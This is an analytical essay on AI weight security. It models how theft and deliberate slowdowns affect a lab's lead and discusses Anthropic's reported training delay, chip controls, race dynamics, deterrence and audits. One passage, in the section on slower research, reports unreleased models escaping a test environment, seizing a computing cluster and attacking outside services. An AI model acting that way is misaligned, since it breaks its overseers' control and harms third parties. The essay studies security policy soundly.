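A leading laboratory that doesn't know whether a rival will steal its weights can still make theft harder before it begins a plan that relies on its lead. But this takes time, and a laboratory that stops development for six weeks to improve its defences loses up to six weeks of its lead.

The first reason to accept that cost is that a theft midway through a slowdown could eliminate the lead before the slowdown ends. Suppose a laboratory that is eight months ahead begins a four-month slowdown while its rival keeps working at the laboratory's previous pace. The rival steals the laboratory's best model in the first month and has it running by the end of the second, when the slowdown has cut the lead to six months. At full speed, the laboratory would have been making the copy out of date, but it has built nothing newer during the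 slowdown, so the copy is still fully up to date. At a conversion of 0.75, the rival is now only a month and a half behind, and it overtakes the laboratory halfway through the fourth month.

Strong security also takes years to build, because of the buildings, chips and staff vetting it needs, so a laboratory that wants it in 2028 has to decide well before then.

A theft is also permanent, because a laboratory can't recall a copied file the way it can cancel a stolen password. Lost time is easier to make up. If the leader works 1.9 times as fast as its rival, as Parrack estimates, it would need about three months to make up a six-week delay and about nine and a half months to regain the 4.5 months lost to the theft in the previous example. But the delay is certain and the theft may never happen, so whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the risk.

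### When a delay pays for itself

Take the same example, with a nominal lead of 8 months, a conversion of 0.75, a copy that is a month old when it runs, and a 50% chance of theft. The average lead is about 5.4 months. Now suppose the leader stops for six weeks, or 1.4 months, and thereby cuts the chance of theft to 10%. Its nominal lead falls to 6.6 months, but its average lead rises:

6.6 − 0.1 × 0.75 × (6.6 − 1) ≈ 6.2 months

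If conversion is only 0.3, the same six-week delay shortens the average lead from about 7.0 months to 6.4. The rival gains so little from the stolen weights that protecting them doesn't make up for the time lost.

A delay lengthens the average lead if it prevents a loss larger than the time it takes. That loss is the fall in the chance of theft multiplied by the months that a theft would close. At a conversion of 0.75, the delay prevents a loss of 0.4 × 5.25 = 2.1 months, which is more than the 1.4 months it takes, but at 0.3 it prevents only 0.4 × 2.1 = 0.84 months. The exact threshold is slightly below 1.4 months because a delay also leaves a thief less of a gap to close. The break-even conversion is about 0.48.

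The table shows how low a delay must bring the chance of theft, starting from 50%, for the average lead to be at least as long as before.

| Lead lost to the delay | Conversion 0.75 | Conversion 0.5 | Conversion 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 49% | 48% | 46% |
| 2 weeks | 44% | 38% | 28% |
| 6 weeks | 29% | 12% | No reduction is enough |
| 3 months | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |

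A three-month stop is never worthwhile on this measure, even if it makes theft impossible. Dean estimates that moving from SL3 to SL5 would take 12 months, which is longer than the whole lead. A leader that hasn't already prepared for SL5 therefore can't stop and wait for it, and has to do most of the work while it keeps building models.

However, an average is a poor guide to whether a plan that needs a minimum amount of time will have enough. The next table gives the chance that it will, again for a six-week delay that cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 10%.

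| Lead the plan needs | Conversion 0.75, no delay | Conversion 0.75, with delay | Conversion 0.3, no delay | Conversion 0.3, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 months | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 months | 50% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 6 months | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 7 months | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The delay can help a plan even when it shortens the average lead. At a conversion of 0.3, a six-month plan's chances rise from 50% to 90%. But the delay can also ruin a plan that needs nearly all of the original lead, such as the seven-month plan.

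The weak point in this argument is the assumed fall in the risk of theft from 50% to 10%. Six weeks is enough to disconnect servers, limit outgoing data and remove access from people who don't need it, but not to build a shielded facility or vet a thousand employees. If the risk actually fell to 40%, the average lead would drop from 5.4 months to 4.9, and the four-month plan's chance of success would rise only from 50% to 60%.

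### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has tried something like this. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei wrote that the extra time was primarily for improving alignment and security, because Anthropic wanted a higher standard of both for the next generation than it had at the time. He said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

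This affects a model that doesn't exist yet, although some headlines described it as a delay to a release. Stopping before training is sensible because a thief can start copying a model's weights as soon as training begins. If a laboratory waits until just before release to improve its security, the model is exposed for the months it spends in training and testing.

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reported that part of the security work is to replace outside suppliers' software with Anthropic's own code.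 That should remove some of the ways attackers could get in through compromised suppliers, although new code has its own flaws.

Smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", according to a footnote quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The delay should therefore set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, and possibly by much less. AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate that Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

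Lifland offered that figure as a criticism, since a delay of three days gives safety researchers almost no extra time. For weight security, though, a small figure is good news. If the delay shortens the lead by three days, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 49% is enough to make up for it, whereas a loss of the full six weeks would require a cut to 29%. However, the model estimates when dangerous capabilities arrive, which isn't quite the same as Anthropic's lead over China. The loss is also small largely because most of the research continues, using existing models that a thief can still steal.

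Other critics doubted that Anthropic had sacrificed much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company might just have finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be an obvious thing for an employee to expose. The staff transfers are better evidence that the company is serious, because they would be hard to fit into a normal training cycle. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could also check by looking at the training schedule.

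The company had reasons to want good publicity. It had gone public 11 days earlier, and Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. Its shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost much, though simultaneous rumours that Anthropic's AI had found ways to defeat encryption may explain part of the rise.

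How much safer the weights will be in January is less certain. Anthropic's roadmap sets July 2027 as the target for broadly hardening its internal systems, so unless the company extends the delay or has sped up that work, it will start training about six months before the target. The delay probably gives Anthropic time for quick improvements that are useful against criminals and ordinary espionage, but less so against a state's top-priority operation.

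A delay by one company also helps the American lead less than it helps that company's own lead. In the earlier example of three companies that each have a 20% chance of losing their weights, making one of them completely secure lowers the chance of at least one theft only from 49% to 36%. Amodei is counting on the others to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take an interest. According to Deutscher, OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model.

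Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he sees limited value in others matching them. But he agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, which is the main thing one has to believe to support a delay of this length.

### Raising security in step with capability

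Anthropic's delay also illustrates the main alternative to putting security first, which is to raise security as models become more dangerous. The companies' safety frameworks work this way. A weak model isn't worth stealing, so SL5 protection for it would be a waste. The approach also gives a company a reason to invest in security, since it can't go ahead with a stronger model until the protection is ready.

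Amodei wants something similar in law, with the government blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He is open to limits on the computing power companies use for research, but prefers thresholds because they reward companies for building safer technology, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He would also like the government to be able to block models, but he expects disputes over judgement calls because no one can yet assess the risks well.

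That problem is acute for weight security, because even the laboratories can't reliably estimate the chance of theft. Amodei's proposal that auditors test weight security with simulated cyberattacks would help, because a threshold that requires security "good enough for this model" would otherwise depend largely on the developer's own opinion.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold in a year. Dean estimates that moving from SL3 to SL5 takes 12 months. A laboratory that began this work only when its model crossed a threshold would have to either stop training for most of that year or train far more capable models without the protection they needed.

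Raising security in step with capability therefore makes sense for measures a laboratory can introduce in weeks, such as tighter access and closer monitoring, but buildings, chips and vetted staff have to be prepared well ahead of the models. The frameworks mostly treat the two kinds of measure alike.

### If no defence can stop a determined state

A more pessimistic view is that a state will get the weights whatever the laboratory does. Some of RAND's experts thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, a six-week stop shortens the lead by six weeks without reducing the chance of theft.

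But security can delay a theft without preventing it. Suppose the stop leaves the chance of theft at 50% but makes the thief slower, so that the copy is four months old by the time it runs. The lead after a theft is then:

6.6 − 0.75 × (6.6 − 4) = 4.65 months

The four-month plan would now work whether or not somebody stole the weights. Even the average lead would rise slightly, to 5.6 months.

If a thief needed a month to get the model running, copying it would have to take three months. For a 10-terabyte model that the thief could shrink to a sixteenth of its size, the laboratory would have to limit outgoing data to about 0.6 megabits per second. A laboratory's own staff of 2,000 would need roughly that much, so the limit is just about feasible for an internal model. The laboratory would also have to prevent the thief from carrying a disk out of the building.

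Pessimists about security have a stronger case if they conclude that nobody should adopt a plan that theft would ruin. A leader that expects its weights to be stolen can still plan around the 2.75 months of lead it would keep, or look for a plan that needs no lead. Even if China steals the weights, security against criminals and weaker states would still be worth having, because somebody could use each additional copy for an attack.

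Not having trained the model yet is the only certain defence against theft of its weights. This is a reason to delay training until the protection is ready, even for someone who doubts how good that protection will be.

### Chips first, or a slower pace first

Others would start with chip controls. Mowshowitz lists MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security as bills that Amodei supports for this purpose. Chip controls are attractive because the government can tighten them without slowing its own laboratories, so they don't use up any of the lead. They also still work after a theft, because they limit how many copies of the model a rival can run and how fast it can do research with them.

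Chip controls are least effective against uses that need few chips, such as cyber operations. New controls also work slowly, because a rival can keep using the chips it already has for years. They suit a leader worried about losing an economic contest or a long research race, but they come too late to make much difference to a laboratory that needs four safe months next spring.

Chip controls and measures against distillation may also make the weights a more attractive target. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that guarding the weights matters more as distillation gets harder, since theft is one of the remaining ways to get at American models. I know of no evidence yet that Chinese agencies have responded by targeting weights more, but it would be odd to restrict chips and distillation while putting off protection against theft, the most valuable route of the three.

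Parrack would start by keeping AI research below full speed, for example by capping the computing power that laboratories use for it, while they continue to sell and use AI. One benefit would be time to secure the laboratories, which he says are not on track to withstand an attack by a state. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from AI company employees, listed the development of security measures among the reasons society may need "the option to buy time".

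Parrack also thinks a slower pace may lose no time overall, because rushing causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such delays, the net time lost to better security would be close to zero, and almost any reduction in the risk of theft would justify it.

Slowing down can give a laboratory time to improve its security, but it doesn't secure anything by itself. A rival can still steal the laboratory's existing models in the meantime. At a 5% monthly chance of theft, an extra six weeks adds about seven percentage points to the risk for those models. The delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses it to work on security, as Anthropic appears to be doing with its transferred staff. Capping research computing power without improving the security of the laboratories' networks would shorten the lead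 and leave the rest of it just as easy to steal.

### The Institute for Progress's list

The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the IFP assessment of the July letter, treats weight security as one job among many. Of its 23 recommendations for preparing for automated AI research, seven are meant to extend the American lead, so that the US has more time and leverage to manage the risks:

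- stronger controls on equipment for making chips
- closing gaps in the controls on AI chips
- help for companies against distillation
- tracking of where American chips are sold
- security guidelines for model weights, with a prototype in a government facility
- enough electricity for AI
- fewer obstacles to building data centres

For the fifth of these, the military, intelligence agencies, CAISI and government-funded research centres would agree on the guidelines. A government prototype would address Nevo's point that companies can't get some of the equipment and methods they need on their own.

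Doing all seven at once is reasonable, since different agencies would be responsible and few of them compete for the same people. But the guidelines should come first, even though they are probably the cheapest item on the list. The new data centres would hold the weights that the guidelines are supposed to protect, and shielding is hard to add to a finished building. If Congress speeds up construction this year and the guidelines arrive in two years, the US will have many data centres that no laboratory can bring up to SL5 without rebuilding them.

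IFP would also slow research only under certain conditions. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move people and chips from that research into spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. A laboratory could use this shift to improve its security, though IFP emphasizes model safety and society's ability to withstand misuse.

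### First in time and first in budget

Separating two meanings of "first" resolves much of the disagreement. Security can come first in time, meaning it has to be ready before the leader begins to use up its lead, or first in priority, meaning it gets money, staff and attention before other things that would also help the plan.

The data centre guidelines come first but need only a small budget. IFP asks for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, about what GPT-4 cost to train, and that would cover much else besides CAISI's help in writing the guidelines. Secure chips also have to be dealt with early, because a laboratory can influence a chip's design only before the manufacturer finalises it. Electricity and computing power need far more money, but a leader can keep adding them while its plan is under way.

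| Plan | Security first in time? | Security first in budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down for several months of safety work | Yes | Yes, until a theft during the slowdown is unlikely |
| Gain a decisive military advantage | Yes | Yes, alongside the chips the plan needs |
| Bargain from a lead of 12 to 24 months | Yes | No, because the lead is too short to begin with |
| Earn more by selling better models | No | No |
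| Agree an international slowdown | Only the slow parts | No, verification comes first |
| Stop without waiting for anybody else | No, but existing weights still need guarding | No |

The case for putting security first, in both senses, is strongest for the slowdown for safety. The slowdown needs a minimum amount of time, its results come too late if the rival catches up halfway through, and the leader makes itself more vulnerable by not building newer models. A military plan also needs early protection, because a rival needs few chips to use a stolen copy for cyber operations, so the conversion is close to 1.

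Bargaining from a lead of 12 to 24 months requires a longer lead than the US has. Even perfect security would preserve only six to eight months. The plan therefore requires lengthening the lead first, mainly with chips and power, and security can only stop a thief from undoing that work. For a company that only wants to sell better models, the average lead is the right measure and conversion is low, so a long pause for security would probably lose it money.

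Some plans don't need a lead. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants Anthropic to stop unconditionally. He criticizes the company's promise not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days. Even if an AI that nobody could stop were six model generations away, he calculates, the promise would delay it by only 84 days. In his view, it doesn't matter whether China is two months behind or eight, because a company on course to cause a catastrophe should stop in either case. Theft would still do some harm, since a thief could continue from where Anthropic stopped.

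IFP's recommendations on verification, resilience and cooperation don't depend on a lead either. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses are useful whoever has the best model, and more so if the weights leak. Methods for checking what other countries do with their chips would make an agreement possible between rivals with equally capable models. A theft could complicate such an agreement, because a government could sign it and then run a stolen model that the other side didn't know it had.

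Lifland hopes for such a deal. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he would want the US to resume as slowly as it could without losing. That fallback does rely on a lead, which the US would need at short notice, after talks had failed and when it was too late to start on new buildings and chips.

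## What stronger security costs and whom it empowers

A laboratory that sets up strong security early bears the expense and the burden on its staff even if nobody ever tries to steal its weights. RAND, whose figures IFP cites, estimates that a secure data centre for running finished models would cost $37–50 million for a pilot and $277–345 million for a full-sized version. The pilot would probably cost less than training GPT-4 did. Secure sites for training would cost far more, but the burden on how people work is probably still greater than the expense.

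### Slower research and fewer outside eyes

If isolation, extra approvals and divided teams slow a laboratory's research by 10% while its rival works at the laboratory's old pace, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months a year for as long as the restrictions last. In a little over four years, the laboratory would lose 5.25 months of its lead, as much as the theft removed in the earlier example. No laboratory seems to have published a measurement of the real slowdown, although Anthropic built its prototype of an isolated network mostly to get one. Until one does, it makes sense to apply the strictest rules only to the few models that a state would most want.

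Stronger security may hurt safety researchers more than most. Those who look for hidden goals in a model often study its weights and internal calculations, which a weight enclave has to keep in. In *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, Assadi argues that secrecy could make it harder to recognise an AI with the wrong goals. Assadi cites the early Cold War as a precedent, because the US built a large thermonuclear arsenal then without seriously studying the catastrophic risks of using it. A laboratory can let its safety staff work inside the enclaves, but fewer people will then be looking for problems, and hardly any will be outsiders.

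Some of the spending on security would be useful even if no one tried to steal the weights, because isolation also makes some safety work easier. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. IFP points out that evaluators could test such models in a secure cluster with less risk of escape.

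Vetting can backfire by driving away talent. During the Cold War, the US deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China. Assadi worries that background checks would weaken the most careful AI projects, because less careful competitors would hire the people those projects rejected. A lab can limit this loss by reserving the toughest checks for staff who can access the weights, as the draft SL5 standard does.

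### Whether rivals should know less about each other

Tighter security may also hide how far a laboratory's research has got. In a well-known model of AI races, this secrecy makes everyone safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

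A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues work out the precautions at which no team would gain by changing its own. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity, *e* | Range of capability, *μ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
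|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, and they seldom win. When both capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. The precautions it can afford depend on the gap:

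leader's safety = capability gap ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With *e* at 1, a gap of 0.6 means a 40% chance of disaster. If a theft closed three quarters of that gap, the chance would rise to 85%. Assadi's main argument against spying is that it shrinks this margin, which a leader could have used for safety. Spying also gives rivals more information about each other and makes them more hostile. Assadi notes that the exposure of the atomic spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have reduced the chances of putting nuclear weapons under international control.

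The result about information is fragile, though. In the fourth row of the table, where enmity is low and capabilities differ little, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, the chance depends on how decisive a small advantage is, which they call *m*:

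chance that the better performer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × performance gap))

With a gap of 0.1, the better performer wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is high. Otherwise, public knowledge reduces the danger more by calming states that learn they are far apart than it increases the danger by alarming states that learn they are close.

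Secrecy may make an AI race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on whether a small lead can decide the winner. A small lead might be decisive if the first company to automate AI research then stayed ahead permanently. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI competition has no finish line and that followers keep catching up. If they are right, openness about capabilities is the safer choice.

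Stopping theft could also leave a rival desperate. Assadi describes a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a hostile state that is far behind may abandon caution because it sees no other way to win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support, based on a preregistered study in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason not to assume that a longer lead always makes a race safer. Assadi still thinks the extra hostility that spying causes outweighs the effect of a rival's desperation.

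Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, so they can't respond to what a rival does later. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed, and a disaster becomes possible when the best model gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low enough, the companies race regardless of how much they can see of each other's progress. If it is high enough, both can hold back even when they see that progress late. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if each company would soon notice the other cheating.

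A company that can hide its progress for *L* months can gain a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) by cheating before its rival reacts. If *g* is 0.5 and *L* is three months, the lead is a month and a half of progress at full speed. Three months is about how long Anthropic used Mythos Preview before the public could buy something similar. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten this lag by reporting on unreleased models. Such reports don't require releasing the weights, so a laboratory can guard its weights closely and still let rivals know roughly how capable its models are.

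### Whether a sealed laboratory invites attack

Some strategists would prefer that rivals could still break into AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no great power would stand by while another built superintelligence alone. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, if those failed, missiles, and the fear of sabotage would hold every state back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MAIM depends on states being able to see into each other's projects, and SL5 would keep their spies out.

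In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. They fear that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its best models.

Securing model weights doesn't protect data centres from missiles, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that large data centres produce too much heat and take up too much space to hide easily underground. Sealing a laboratory's networks would therefore rule out spying and hacking but leave a rival its violent options. This is a good reason to worry about security that leaves outsiders unsure what a laboratory is doing.

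Critics doubt that spying would keep the peace anyway. Jason Ross Arnold warns in a commentary for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states will misread what they see. Chips and data centres are visible, but progress also comes from new algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 model took senior American officials by surprise in January 2025. A government might attack a rival that was only building a national cloud service, or miss a real breakthrough. Arnold adds that spies who get close enough to monitor a project can also steal from it. A week earlier, in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Arnold had warned that American AI research was critically vulnerable to theft. The two positions are compatible, because leaving a laboratory open to spies achieves little if what they learn is too unclear to act on safely.

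Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, since a state would lose about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats could still push the state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on defence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a few months into an overwhelming lead.

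A rival would have less reason to attack if it didn't fear losing its nuclear deterrent. Arbel and Tokson think it is far from clear that even radically advanced AI could disable China's deterrent, because many of its nuclear systems are not networked. But they warn that one state may mistake another's defensive measures for preparations to attack.

Another way to discourage an attack is to make it achieve less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes doing this by making the whole AI ecosystem more resilient. The idea comes from developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. Secure laboratories fit this approach much better than they fit MAIM.

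Strong weight security probably prevents more sabotage than it provokes, since the access a thief needs is also useful to a saboteur. It is most likely to provoke sabotage if it suddenly hides a laboratory's work just as a rival starts to fear a breakthrough. Building the protection early and openly explaining its purpose would reduce that risk.

### Who controls a lead that cannot leak

Security that works against rivals also keeps power with whoever owns the model. IFP thinks tighter chip controls and less distillation could, at best, extend the American lead from about eight months to more than two years, with secure weights protecting that lead. It also lists concentrated power among the risks of automated AI research. A company might keep AI for itself that is far better than anything others could buy, then use it for economic power, hacking or persuasion.

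Leaks have limited such advantages before. Arbel and Tokson give the example of Google, which published the transformer design that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used to take the lead. In 1944 Ted Hall, one of the spies at Los Alamos, justified leaking by saying he wanted to keep the Soviet Union from facing blackmail at a peace conference. Half a century later, he suggested that an American monopoly might have led the US to drop an atomic bomb on China.

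The Manhattan Project also shows how owners can use secrecy to evade oversight. General Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's huge budget and cut it off, or investigate its leaders after the war. Assadi, drawing on Wellerstein's history, reports that Groves's security system largely kept the project hidden from politicians and the public but failed to stop Soviet spies. Secrecy rules also tend to outlast the reasons for them. A laboratory could likewise cite the Chinese threat as a reason not to tell regulators how it uses its best model.

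Stealing a model is very different from sharing it widely, because a successful theft by China would only add a second powerful owner. If an American company used its AI to manipulate American voters or crush competitors, China's copy would not weaken the company at home. China would also be free of the safeguards and outside scrutiny that constrain the original owner.

Hall's argument is more convincing about relations between states, because a second owner can deter the first from threatening it. The second owner may also become bolder, as Stalin apparently did before the Korean War. No one can choose who steals a model, or ensure that it is stolen only if its owner turns out to be dangerous. A government that wants to limit a company's power can require it to release models, share access or accept oversight, and none of these requires leaving the weights easy to steal.

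### Secret weights and open conduct

Outsiders rarely need a copy of the weights to judge what a company is doing. An evaluator can send questions to a model inside a secure enclave and read the answers. Companies can share other facts more widely, depending on how much those facts would help a rival. The following division is rough.

| What outsiders want to know | Value to a rival | Who could see it |
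|---|---|---|
| The weights | Very high | A few staff and machines inside the enclave |
| Training methods | High | A few vetted auditors, on site |
| How capable the internal models are | Some, since it shows what is possible | Regulators, with a summary for the public |
| Who uses the internal models, and for what | Little | Auditors and regulators, with a summary for the public |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits that would cover a company's internal use of AI, its security and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as the products it sells. Some auditors could read sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share directly. The public would get a shortened or redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get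 the full one.

Auditors are also a security risk, since they could leak what they learn. They would need the same vetting as the staff whose secrets they see, and each should see only what a check requires. A company could abuse this limit to hide problems, so someone else has to decide what a check requires.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The second level gives auditors more private information and makes them less dependent on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An American regulator might accept the second level for now, because it can punish a company that lies. The Chinese government can't punish an American company, and it would have good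 reason to doubt an auditor hired by one.

IFP wants to work on this problem by building a fully verifiable data centre and developing other ways to check how countries use their chips. It points out that the US and the Soviet Union verified nuclear agreements without trusting each other. Their inspectors could count missiles, but AI inspectors would have to find out what a computer is doing without learning enough to copy the model. Until inspectors can do that, a rival will have to judge a sealed laboratory partly by its chips, its electricity use and the models it releases.
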